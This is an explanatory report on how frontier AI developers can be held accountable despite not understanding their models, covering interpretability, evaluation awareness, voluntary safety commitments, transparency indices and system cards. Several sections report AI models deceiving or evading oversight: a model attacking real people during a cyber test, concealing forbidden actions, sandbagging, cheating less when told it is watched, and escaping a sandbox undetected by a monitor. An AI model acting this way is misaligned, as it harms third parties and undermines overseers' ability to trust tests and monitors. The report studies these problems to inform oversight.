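# Accountability and transparency norms for AI developers who do not fully understand their systems

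## What developers say they do not know, and what accountability means

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. Laws define the category by the amount of computing used in training, and sometimes by revenue as well. These companies say openly that they cannot fully explain how their models work or predict what the models will do, yet they sell them. This raises questions of accountability and transparency. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Transparency means making information available to the public, a regulator or a chosen outside reviewer. Both duties are familiar from other industries, but they are harder to fulfil in AI because developers cannot answer some of the questions that a regulator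 or an injured person would most want settled.

### Why a trained model differs from ordinary software

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, someone wrote the code that shows the button and charges the card, and an engineer can read that code to find out why a charge went through. A large language model has no such code for its behaviour. Engineers write a fairly short program that defines a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in text as numbers, multiplies and combines them using the weights, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training starts with nearly random weights and repeatedly adjusts them by small amounts to improve the network's predictions. Later rounds reward the answers that people or automatic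 graders prefer. Nobody chooses the value of any particular weight or can look up what it is for.

The tipping example comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Generative systems, the essay says, are "grown more than they are built", a phrase Amodei credits to co-founder Chris Olah. Developers choose the network's design, the data and the training method, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but the exact result is hard to predict and hard to explain afterwards. The essay calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic's researchers publish their work on the problem, says of these systems that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

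Interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, has given developers a partial understanding of their models. Most individual neurons respond to many unrelated words and concepts, which lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons but makes the neurons hard to interpret. Researchers now use sparse autoencoders, a signal-processing technique, to find combinations of neurons that correspond to a single recognisable concept, or "feature". Amodei reported more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and guessed that even a small model may hold a billion or more. Researchers have also traced by hand a few of an expected several million circuits, the paths by which features activate other features. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the Dallas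 feature activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them with interpretability tools. Those teams knew there was a flaw to find, whereas a developer inspecting a new model does not know whether there is one.

In 2025 Amodei was willing to bet heavily that interpretability would become a dependable diagnostic tool, comparable to a medical scan, within five to ten years. Two leading teams have since adopted more modest, or at least nearer-term, goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lewis Smith and colleagues explained in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main agenda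 had long been "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", but its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason was the need to investigate incidents in which Claude and other systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Amodei's 2025 essay had put unexpected behaviour below "major levels of concern". Both teams still work on interpretability, but a rule that assumed a full mechanical explanation of a model would currently require something that neither team still treats as its main goal.

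### Four kinds of uncertainty

The statement that developers do not understand their systems covers several gaps that call for different evidence and that support different excuses.

One gap in developers' knowledge is how a model produces a given output. The chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, is a partial substitute for a mechanical explanation because people or other models can read it. That substitute is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a report by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026); the earlier models in the comparison reached about six minutes. Lindsey described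 a similar jump in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models grow more intelligent, although they call the two measures behind that forecast imperfect proxies (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

Developers also do not know the full extent of what a model can do. Passing a test can show that a model has an ability, but failing one does not show that the ability is missing. A better prompt, more tools or more time might bring it out, or the model might be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of how large the severe risks from its models are, lists among its limitations the possibilities that the models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and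 that capabilities change suddenly with scale. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described how fast release schedules and soaring computing costs were straining the people who evaluate frontier models in July 2026. A developer has some control over its schedule and testing budget, so some of what it does not know about capabilities results from its own choices.

Developers can know that a model is able to do something without knowing whether it will, and the past year's most uncomfortable evidence concerns what models will do. In November 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025), rated most current models "pretty well aligned", meaning that they mostly do what their makers intend, and worried chiefly about later ones. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which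 a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, as was their practice then, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Olli Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results. Asking a model about right and wrong is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do.

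Last, developers do not know what a model's use will cause, because that depends on people and institutions at least as much as on the model. *Evaluation Awareness*, an IAPS policy brief, points out that organisations already give AI agents broad access to their networks so that the agents can defend critical infrastructure. With that access, an agent that had seemed cooperative in testing could accumulate credentials or resist being shut down. The result could be anything from a wasted afternoon to a power cut, depending on the permissions the operator granted, the backups it kept and how quickly its staff noticed. The developer may see none of these, so even a perfect account of the model's internals would not be enough to predict the outcome. Laboratory results also do not establish how models behave in ordinary use. UK AISI found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving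 specified content out of their written reasoning when a tester tells them to, but 凤凰网科技 noted that the institute had no figures on how often models do anything like this in ordinary use.

A developer can truthfully say that nobody knows how its model arrived at a particular sentence and still be responsible for explaining which abilities it looked for, how hard it looked, what it had already seen the model do, and who it gave access to.

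### Evaluation awareness and the value of a clean test

Developers cannot read a model's dispositions off its weights, so they rely heavily on tests. These tests can be less informative when the model recognizes that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its makers intend when it has an opportunity to do otherwise.

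The 96% measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often doing so changed its behavior. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring the latter. Its investigators used interpretability tools to look for internal signs of test awareness, and a judge model then scored how closely those signs were connected to the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous cheema (2026), reports that the score tied awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for publishing this share with little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much.

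How much a developer learns from a passed test depends on how often a faulty model would pass it, which nobody knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten has a serious hidden fault, that a sound model always passes the test, and that a faulty model passes it 20% of the time. A pass then cuts the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2%. If the faulty model instead usually recognises the test and so passes 90% of the time, a pass cuts the chance only to about 9%. The developer has then learned almost nothing, even though the recorded result is the same.

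The public record contains one rough measurement of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. (Fable 5.2 shares a system card with Mythos 5.2. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.) The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, very artificial environment, and peralice calls the result tentative. Still, it points in a worrying direction for anyone reading test results, because the model behaved better when told that its behaviour was being measured.

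A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines reassuring results more than alarming ones. A model that behaves well in a test may be reliably well behaved, or may behave well only when it is being tested. If it behaves badly, that behaviour has at least been observed. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even where the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer might argue that a model misbehaved only because it believed everything around it was simulated, and Mythos 5 did often reason this way about the people it attacked, but they found its justifications invalid. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models had also gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of their US counterparts within a few months.

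If tests before release prove less, supervision during use matters more, but it is also getting harder. In a post, UK AISI says that "alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee that models will behave as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Jordan Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the post, concludes that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one experiment, the researchers asked models to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out went undetected by the monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes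 the 64% of runs in which it refused to take part. According to 凤凰网科技, the monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

### What it means to hold a developer to account

Scholars of public administration still widely use the definition of accountability that the political scientist Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, a regulator, a professional body or the press, and the consequences can range from a fine to a loss of reputation.

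Under this definition, publishing a document, however candid, does not amount to accountability unless someone can question the publisher and act on the answers. Accountability also concerns conduct, so a frontier developer that cannot explain its model can still explain why it released the model when it did, what its staff knew at the time, and which warning signs they did and did not follow up. It must also justify acting despite what it did not understand about the model.

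Computing had problems with accountability long before large language models. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to it in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). The first is the problem of many hands, in which so many people and firms contribute to a system that no single one appears to have caused the harm. Nissenbaum's main illustration was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures in software, hardware design, testing and the handling of complaints. The second is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, which makes preventable errors seem unavoidable. The third is blaming the computer, after which people tend to stop looking for a person who was responsible. The fourth is that software companies claim full ownership rights over their products while their licences disclaim responsibility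 for what the products do.

All of these barriers have a present-day form. The UK AISI incident involved many hands, since Anthropic trained the model and the institute ran it with internet access on and safeguards off. The old claim that bugs are inevitable has become the claim that all models misbehave sometimes, which is true but doesn't explain any particular decision. Blaming the machine is easier than it was in 1996, because a model writes out reasons and takes many steps without instruction. The sentence "Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions" is accurate, and both organisations later published investigations, but on its own the sentence names only the software and leaves out everyone who could be asked to do something differently. Uncertainty adds to the problem, because a developer that cannot say why its model acted may have no explanation more specific than "the model did it".

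### Disclosure to the public, to regulators and to reviewers

Bovens's question of who the forum is has at least three answers in AI: the public, a regulator, and a reviewer chosen by the developer. The word "transparency" tends to blur them, though a developer can disclose a lot to one and nothing to the others. Public disclosures such as system cards reach customers, journalists, independent researchers and people who may later claim an injury. These readers can compare companies and object publicly, but they usually cannot demand a reply, and they see only what the developer is willing to let rivals and attackers see. Disclosure to a regulator can include trade secrets and security details. A regulator may also have legal power to ask further questions and penalise false answers, but outsiders have to trust that it has the staff and the will to use that power. The chosen reviewer can get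 the deepest access, including to internal systems and unreleased models, but that access normally depends on an agreement with the developer, and the reviewer has no power to fine anyone.

Survey evidence suggests that current transparency practices suit insiders best. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Genevieve Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people: 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build products with it and 56 who work on policy. Among the builders, 53% thought that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of the policy group and 28% of ordinary users. The researchers recruited partly online and partly through their own acquaintances, so the percentages do not describe any national population. The groups also only loosely match the audiences for safety disclosure. It may matter more that the groups wanted much the same things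 from transparency, above all accuracy and privacy, but differed in how far they were getting them.

### Two opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty

People who agree on how little anyone knows about these systems disagree sharply about what the law should do. One camp concludes that rules should be light and easy to change. Amodei argued in 2025 that interpretability testing was too immature for lawmakers to specify what to require. He proposed instead that companies should have to disclose their safety practices and how they carry them out, as Anthropic also suggested to California. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see who was behaving more responsibly. Later events give the argument some support. A statute written in 2025 that treated readable chains of thought as the standard safeguard would already be relying on something that UK AISI, OpenAI and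 Anthropic all describe as weakening. Critics can reply that this kind of disclosure passes on the developer's own picture of the danger, including its blind spots, and that a company arguing for light rules would itself be subject to them.

The other camp holds that a developer should have to show that its model is safe before releasing it, and some bills in the US Congress would require government approval first. On this view, the party that creates a risk and profits from it should bear the burden of not knowing, and the public should not serve as the test population. The law already does something similar in places. Amodei observed that where lenders must be able to explain their mortgage decisions, opacity is a legal barrier to using these models. A safety requirement also need not demand a complete theory of how the product works. Medicines regulators approve drugs on the strength of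 clinical trials, even when how the drugs work is only partly understood.

The hardest objection to a duty to show safety is that a model, unlike a pill, may behave differently when it is being tested. If a clean result proves as little as the figures on evaluation awareness suggest, developers might be unable to meet the duty, or might meet it with paperwork that regulators cannot assess. Supporters can answer that a product should be held back if nobody can show it is safe. Opponents can reply that holding models back would delay their benefits, including medical and scientific uses, and would give power to whichever officials decided what counted as proof.

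Much of the disagreement is about whether the mistakes would be reversible. If a bad release mostly causes harm that people can notice and repair, then disclosure followed by correction looks sensible, and early mandates risk writing the wrong test into law. If a single release could cause mass casualties, learning from experience is a poor plan. Both sides can draw on Amodei's essay, in which he asks governments for light-touch rules but also calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how highly autonomous systems at the centre of the economy and national security work.

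## Voluntary commitments and published model documentation, 2023 to 2026

For most of the period since 2023, what the public learned about frontier models depended on what developers chose to publish. Governments tried to influence that choice by asking for voluntary commitments, which they could get faster than they could pass laws and without first settling what a safe model looks like. Companies signed readily, but checking whether they had kept the commitments was much harder, partly because the commitments defined success loosely.

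### What the companies promised

The Biden White House obtained the first voluntary commitments in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, 2024). The companies made eight commitments, including to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find faults before release (red-teaming), to share information about dangers with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety test results.

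*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier of the day, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore have launched a new flagship model without having to publish a report on it. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, but the White House set up no way to monitor them and attached no penalty for breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, but it would struggle to prove that a company had falsely promised to "empower" its safety team.

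In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework describing how it would assess and limit severe risks from its models. The framework would set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. The UK government stressed that, "in the extreme", the companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

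In the Seoul text, companies also promised to be transparent with the public about how they were carrying out these commitments, except where the information would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive details to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They would give trusted bodies, including their home governments, more detail than they gave the public. Each company decided when an exception applied. It also chose the thresholds that would oblige it to stop, so it could technically keep its promise by setting them high. As with the White House commitments, the main penalty for breaking a promise was embarrassment.

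President Trump and six companies signed the third set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in 2023 and 2024, attended the meeting but did not sign. It also cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the text. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner the week before.

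*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the Accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and see that problems get fixed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. According to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

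None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything. In 2023 and 2024 companies promised reports that anyone could read, but under the Accord the findings go to the company's own directors. The Accord could still improve checking, although the company chooses the auditor. An injured person would have no right under the Accord to see what the auditor found.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the reporters that the Accord tries to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. Alex Pascal of the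 Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society objected that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, shows that the signatories and their allies also differed, with Amodei calling the Accord only "a start" and Trump's adviser David Sacks presenting it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

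The Accord originally had no dates. At a meeting on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on the board committee, which they "will aim to" have meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the year-end deadline before its auditor had examined anything.

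### How far companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues tested the eight 2023 commitments by breaking them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For each of the 16 signatories, they searched for evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point when its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

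A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Silence is easiest to excuse on the security of model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief, and some signatories barely develop models of their own. A high score also does not show that the commitments changed anything, because a company could score full marks for things it was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after signing, each company should publish what it has done about each commitment and whether it would have done so anyway.

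The indicators also showed how vague some of the commitments were. One indicator was whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. A blog post announcing a new team might count as evidence, but it would not show whether that team could delay a launch. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The Accord's December deadlines partly do this, since a company has either hired an auditor or not. But the requirement that controls "work" is as vague as anything in the 2023 text.

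The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tracked these documents since 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, updated December 2025) lists 12 companies that had published one, compared with the 20 that had promised to. Nine of the 12 policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company would strengthen its safeguards. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development, but only six had both kinds of halting condition: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Half of the published frameworks therefore contained in full the commitment that the British government had singled out in Seoul, neither to develop nor to deploy a model whose risks could not be reduced.

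METR recorded only whether a policy contained an element, not how strong the element was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

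Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a number or precise description to define them. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. If a trial found that a model raised novices' success rate in the laboratory from 5% to 8%, evaluators could disagree about whether that was meaningful, and the definition would not settle the matter.

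Microsoft defends the qualitative thresholds in its framework as giving "important flexibility" while the understanding of these risks is still developing. A precise number can turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a company may then meet it and still miss the danger. But flexibility also leaves the company as the only judge of whether it has crossed its own threshold. Even xAI, whose policy relied on numbers more than most, described them as thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize".

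Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Some companies measured risk relative to their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry without any one company breaking its policy. Some had also weakened earlier commitments without publishing a reason. METR found that all 12 policies expressed an intention to set up some form of oversight, but seven of the 12 scored zero in the SaferAI grading for involving internal auditors.

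Most of the frameworks scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks, a gap that matters particularly for developers who cannot predict how their own systems will behave. The frameworks concentrated on dangers the company had already named, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and seldom set out a process for noticing other kinds of harm.

These grades have several limitations. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes better risk management, and they used a standard that members of their team helped develop. They scored written commitments, so a company might behave better or worse than its document suggests. Aviation and nuclear power also had decades of accidents and near misses to learn from. The study's most useful comparison is between AI companies, which avoids this last problem. A company that adopted the strongest existing version of each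 commitment in the industry would score 51%, nearly three times the median. Much of the gap is in governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them.

### The late documentation of Gemini 2.5 Pro

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro depended largely on a word that the commitments left undefined. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, first to developers and paying subscribers and within days to anyone who used its free Gemini app. It did not publish a system card, which Google calls a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release "experimental". Doshi said Google had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

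Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. The six-page card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for severe risks. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the documentation "meager" and described a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said the thin, late documentation made it impossible to verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments. Google released a fuller version at the end of April and later a long technical report. According to that report, the model had reached an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, but not the capability threshold.

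In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable and to name the outside bodies that had tested each model. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by UK AISI and other outside testers.

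Neither the White House nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for publication or specifies whether an experimental model open to the public counts as released or deployed. Google could therefore maintain that it had kept its promises, and its critics could dispute that. A model under active development changes from week to week, so a card written early can soon be out of date. That is a reason to put a version number on the card rather than withhold it, since people were already using the model. OpenAI relied on a similar distinction in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. In each case, the company responsible for the report also decided whether its model required one.

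### Measuring disclosure across the industry

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023 to measure how much the developers of large, general-purpose models disclose. For the third and most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safety measures; and its effects on the world, including who uses it and for what. The researchers asked each company for a transparency report and compiled the information themselves for the six that did not provide one. After scoring the disclosures, they discussed the results with the companies.

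The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six points each. The top score, however, rose from 85 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, when IBM disclosed six items that no other company did. The lowest scores in 2025 were 14 each, for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney.

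Part of the drop in the average reflects changes to the index. In 2025 the researchers substantially rewrote the indicators, adding new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies also score higher when they cooperate. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted reports, and much of that year's improvement came from information they published for the index. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for some companies, including Mistral and Anthropic. But some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not.

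Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, how people use the finished models, and the effects of that use. They published more about safety and capability tests, but often not enough for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that saw the answers during training can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

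The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very high one. The same firms scored near the top in the White House study, perhaps because it rewarded safety programmes that large developers are more likely to have. The two studies share authors and use a similar method, so they are not fully independent evidence.

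The AI21 Labs disclosure also shows that an index of this kind can measure whether a company discloses information, but not how accurate or useful that information is. In 2024 the company reported that training its model had produced between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This counted as reporting its emissions, although so wide a range mostly showed that the company did not know what they were. If AI21 Labs had instead published a single confident figure that was wrong, the scorers could not have checked it, because the index relies on what companies disclose. Similarly, a developer can earn credit for publishing a safety test of whether its model deceives people, even if the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

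### What system cards admit about their own limits

A good system card can handle this problem better than an index, because developers can explain how far they trust each result. In the best cards, they have become frank about this. A detailed example is Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026 and since followed by cards for several newer models.

In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic discloses that it gave early versions of the model to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so Apollo doubted it could learn much without designing new experiments. There was no time to do this before the release, and Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic says this should count as evidence neither for nor against the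 model's alignment. A less careful company could have truthfully reported only that an outside evaluator had found nothing seriously wrong.

The card also reported conflicting evidence on whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, an ability that Anthropic's safety framework treated as a capability threshold. The model had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so they could no longer show that it lacked this ability. On one programming task, the model achieved more than twice as much improvement with an experimental set-up as with Anthropic's standard tools, which suggested that the standard test understated what it could do. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, mainly because none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

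The sixteen employees surveyed were a small group with a stake in the result, and they were giving a forecast. Readers can at least see from the card that the conclusion rests on these employees' judgement rather than on its long tables of test scores. Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder. It also disclosed that staff working under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 itself to find faults in the software that evaluated it. If the model had been misaligned, it could in principle have influenced its own results.

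Such candour has limits. The later card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did not give a figure for how much test awareness affected the models' behaviour, a gap that cheema criticised. Readers need this figure to know how much to discount the reassuring results. Under the voluntary commitments, nobody could require Anthropic to produce it, and the company released the models without it.

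## Extra safeguards when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

Tests of a new model often fail to settle whether it has a dangerous capability. The developer must then decide whether to treat the model as safe or as dangerous until there is better evidence. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each treated models as dangerous because of such doubts about biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI delayed one model because of a similar doubt about cyberattacks, and cancelled the release of another after it did badly in alignment tests.

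### Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May of that year, the company had released all its models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-3 required defences that could withstand sophisticated criminals or terrorists. Anthropic had to apply the higher level if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

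Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had concluded its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 safeguards, but started preparing them anyway. The evidence on Claude Opus 4 was more worrying. In one trial described in the model's system card, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The averages had wide margins of error, and writing a good plan is much easier than producing a working weapon. An experiment that asked novices to build one would give better evidence, but nobody could responsibly run it.

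Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) reports that Anthropic said it could not "clearly rule out" that Opus 4 had the dangerous capability. Anthropic released the model under ASL-3 protections while telling the public it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It did rule out the need for the next level of protection.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that reliably get a model to give long, detailed help despite its training. They were not meant to stop someone from learning a single well-known fact, such as the formula for sarin. Anthropic also exempted some users from the classifiers. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including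 a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit means a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives security staff a better chance of noticing.

The precautions were a fairly small burden for Anthropic. It expected the classifiers to add moderately to its computing costs and to block some legitimate questions, but it could still sell the model. It also published a long report on the safeguards, so outsiders knew about the doubt and the response to it, but they had no say in what happened next. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded, by its own judgement, that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

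### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach" and rated the agent "High" in biology. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did not allow the company to release a High model until its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk.

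Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said much the same publicly. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included training the agent to refuse suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. Another employee said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures, although nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous.

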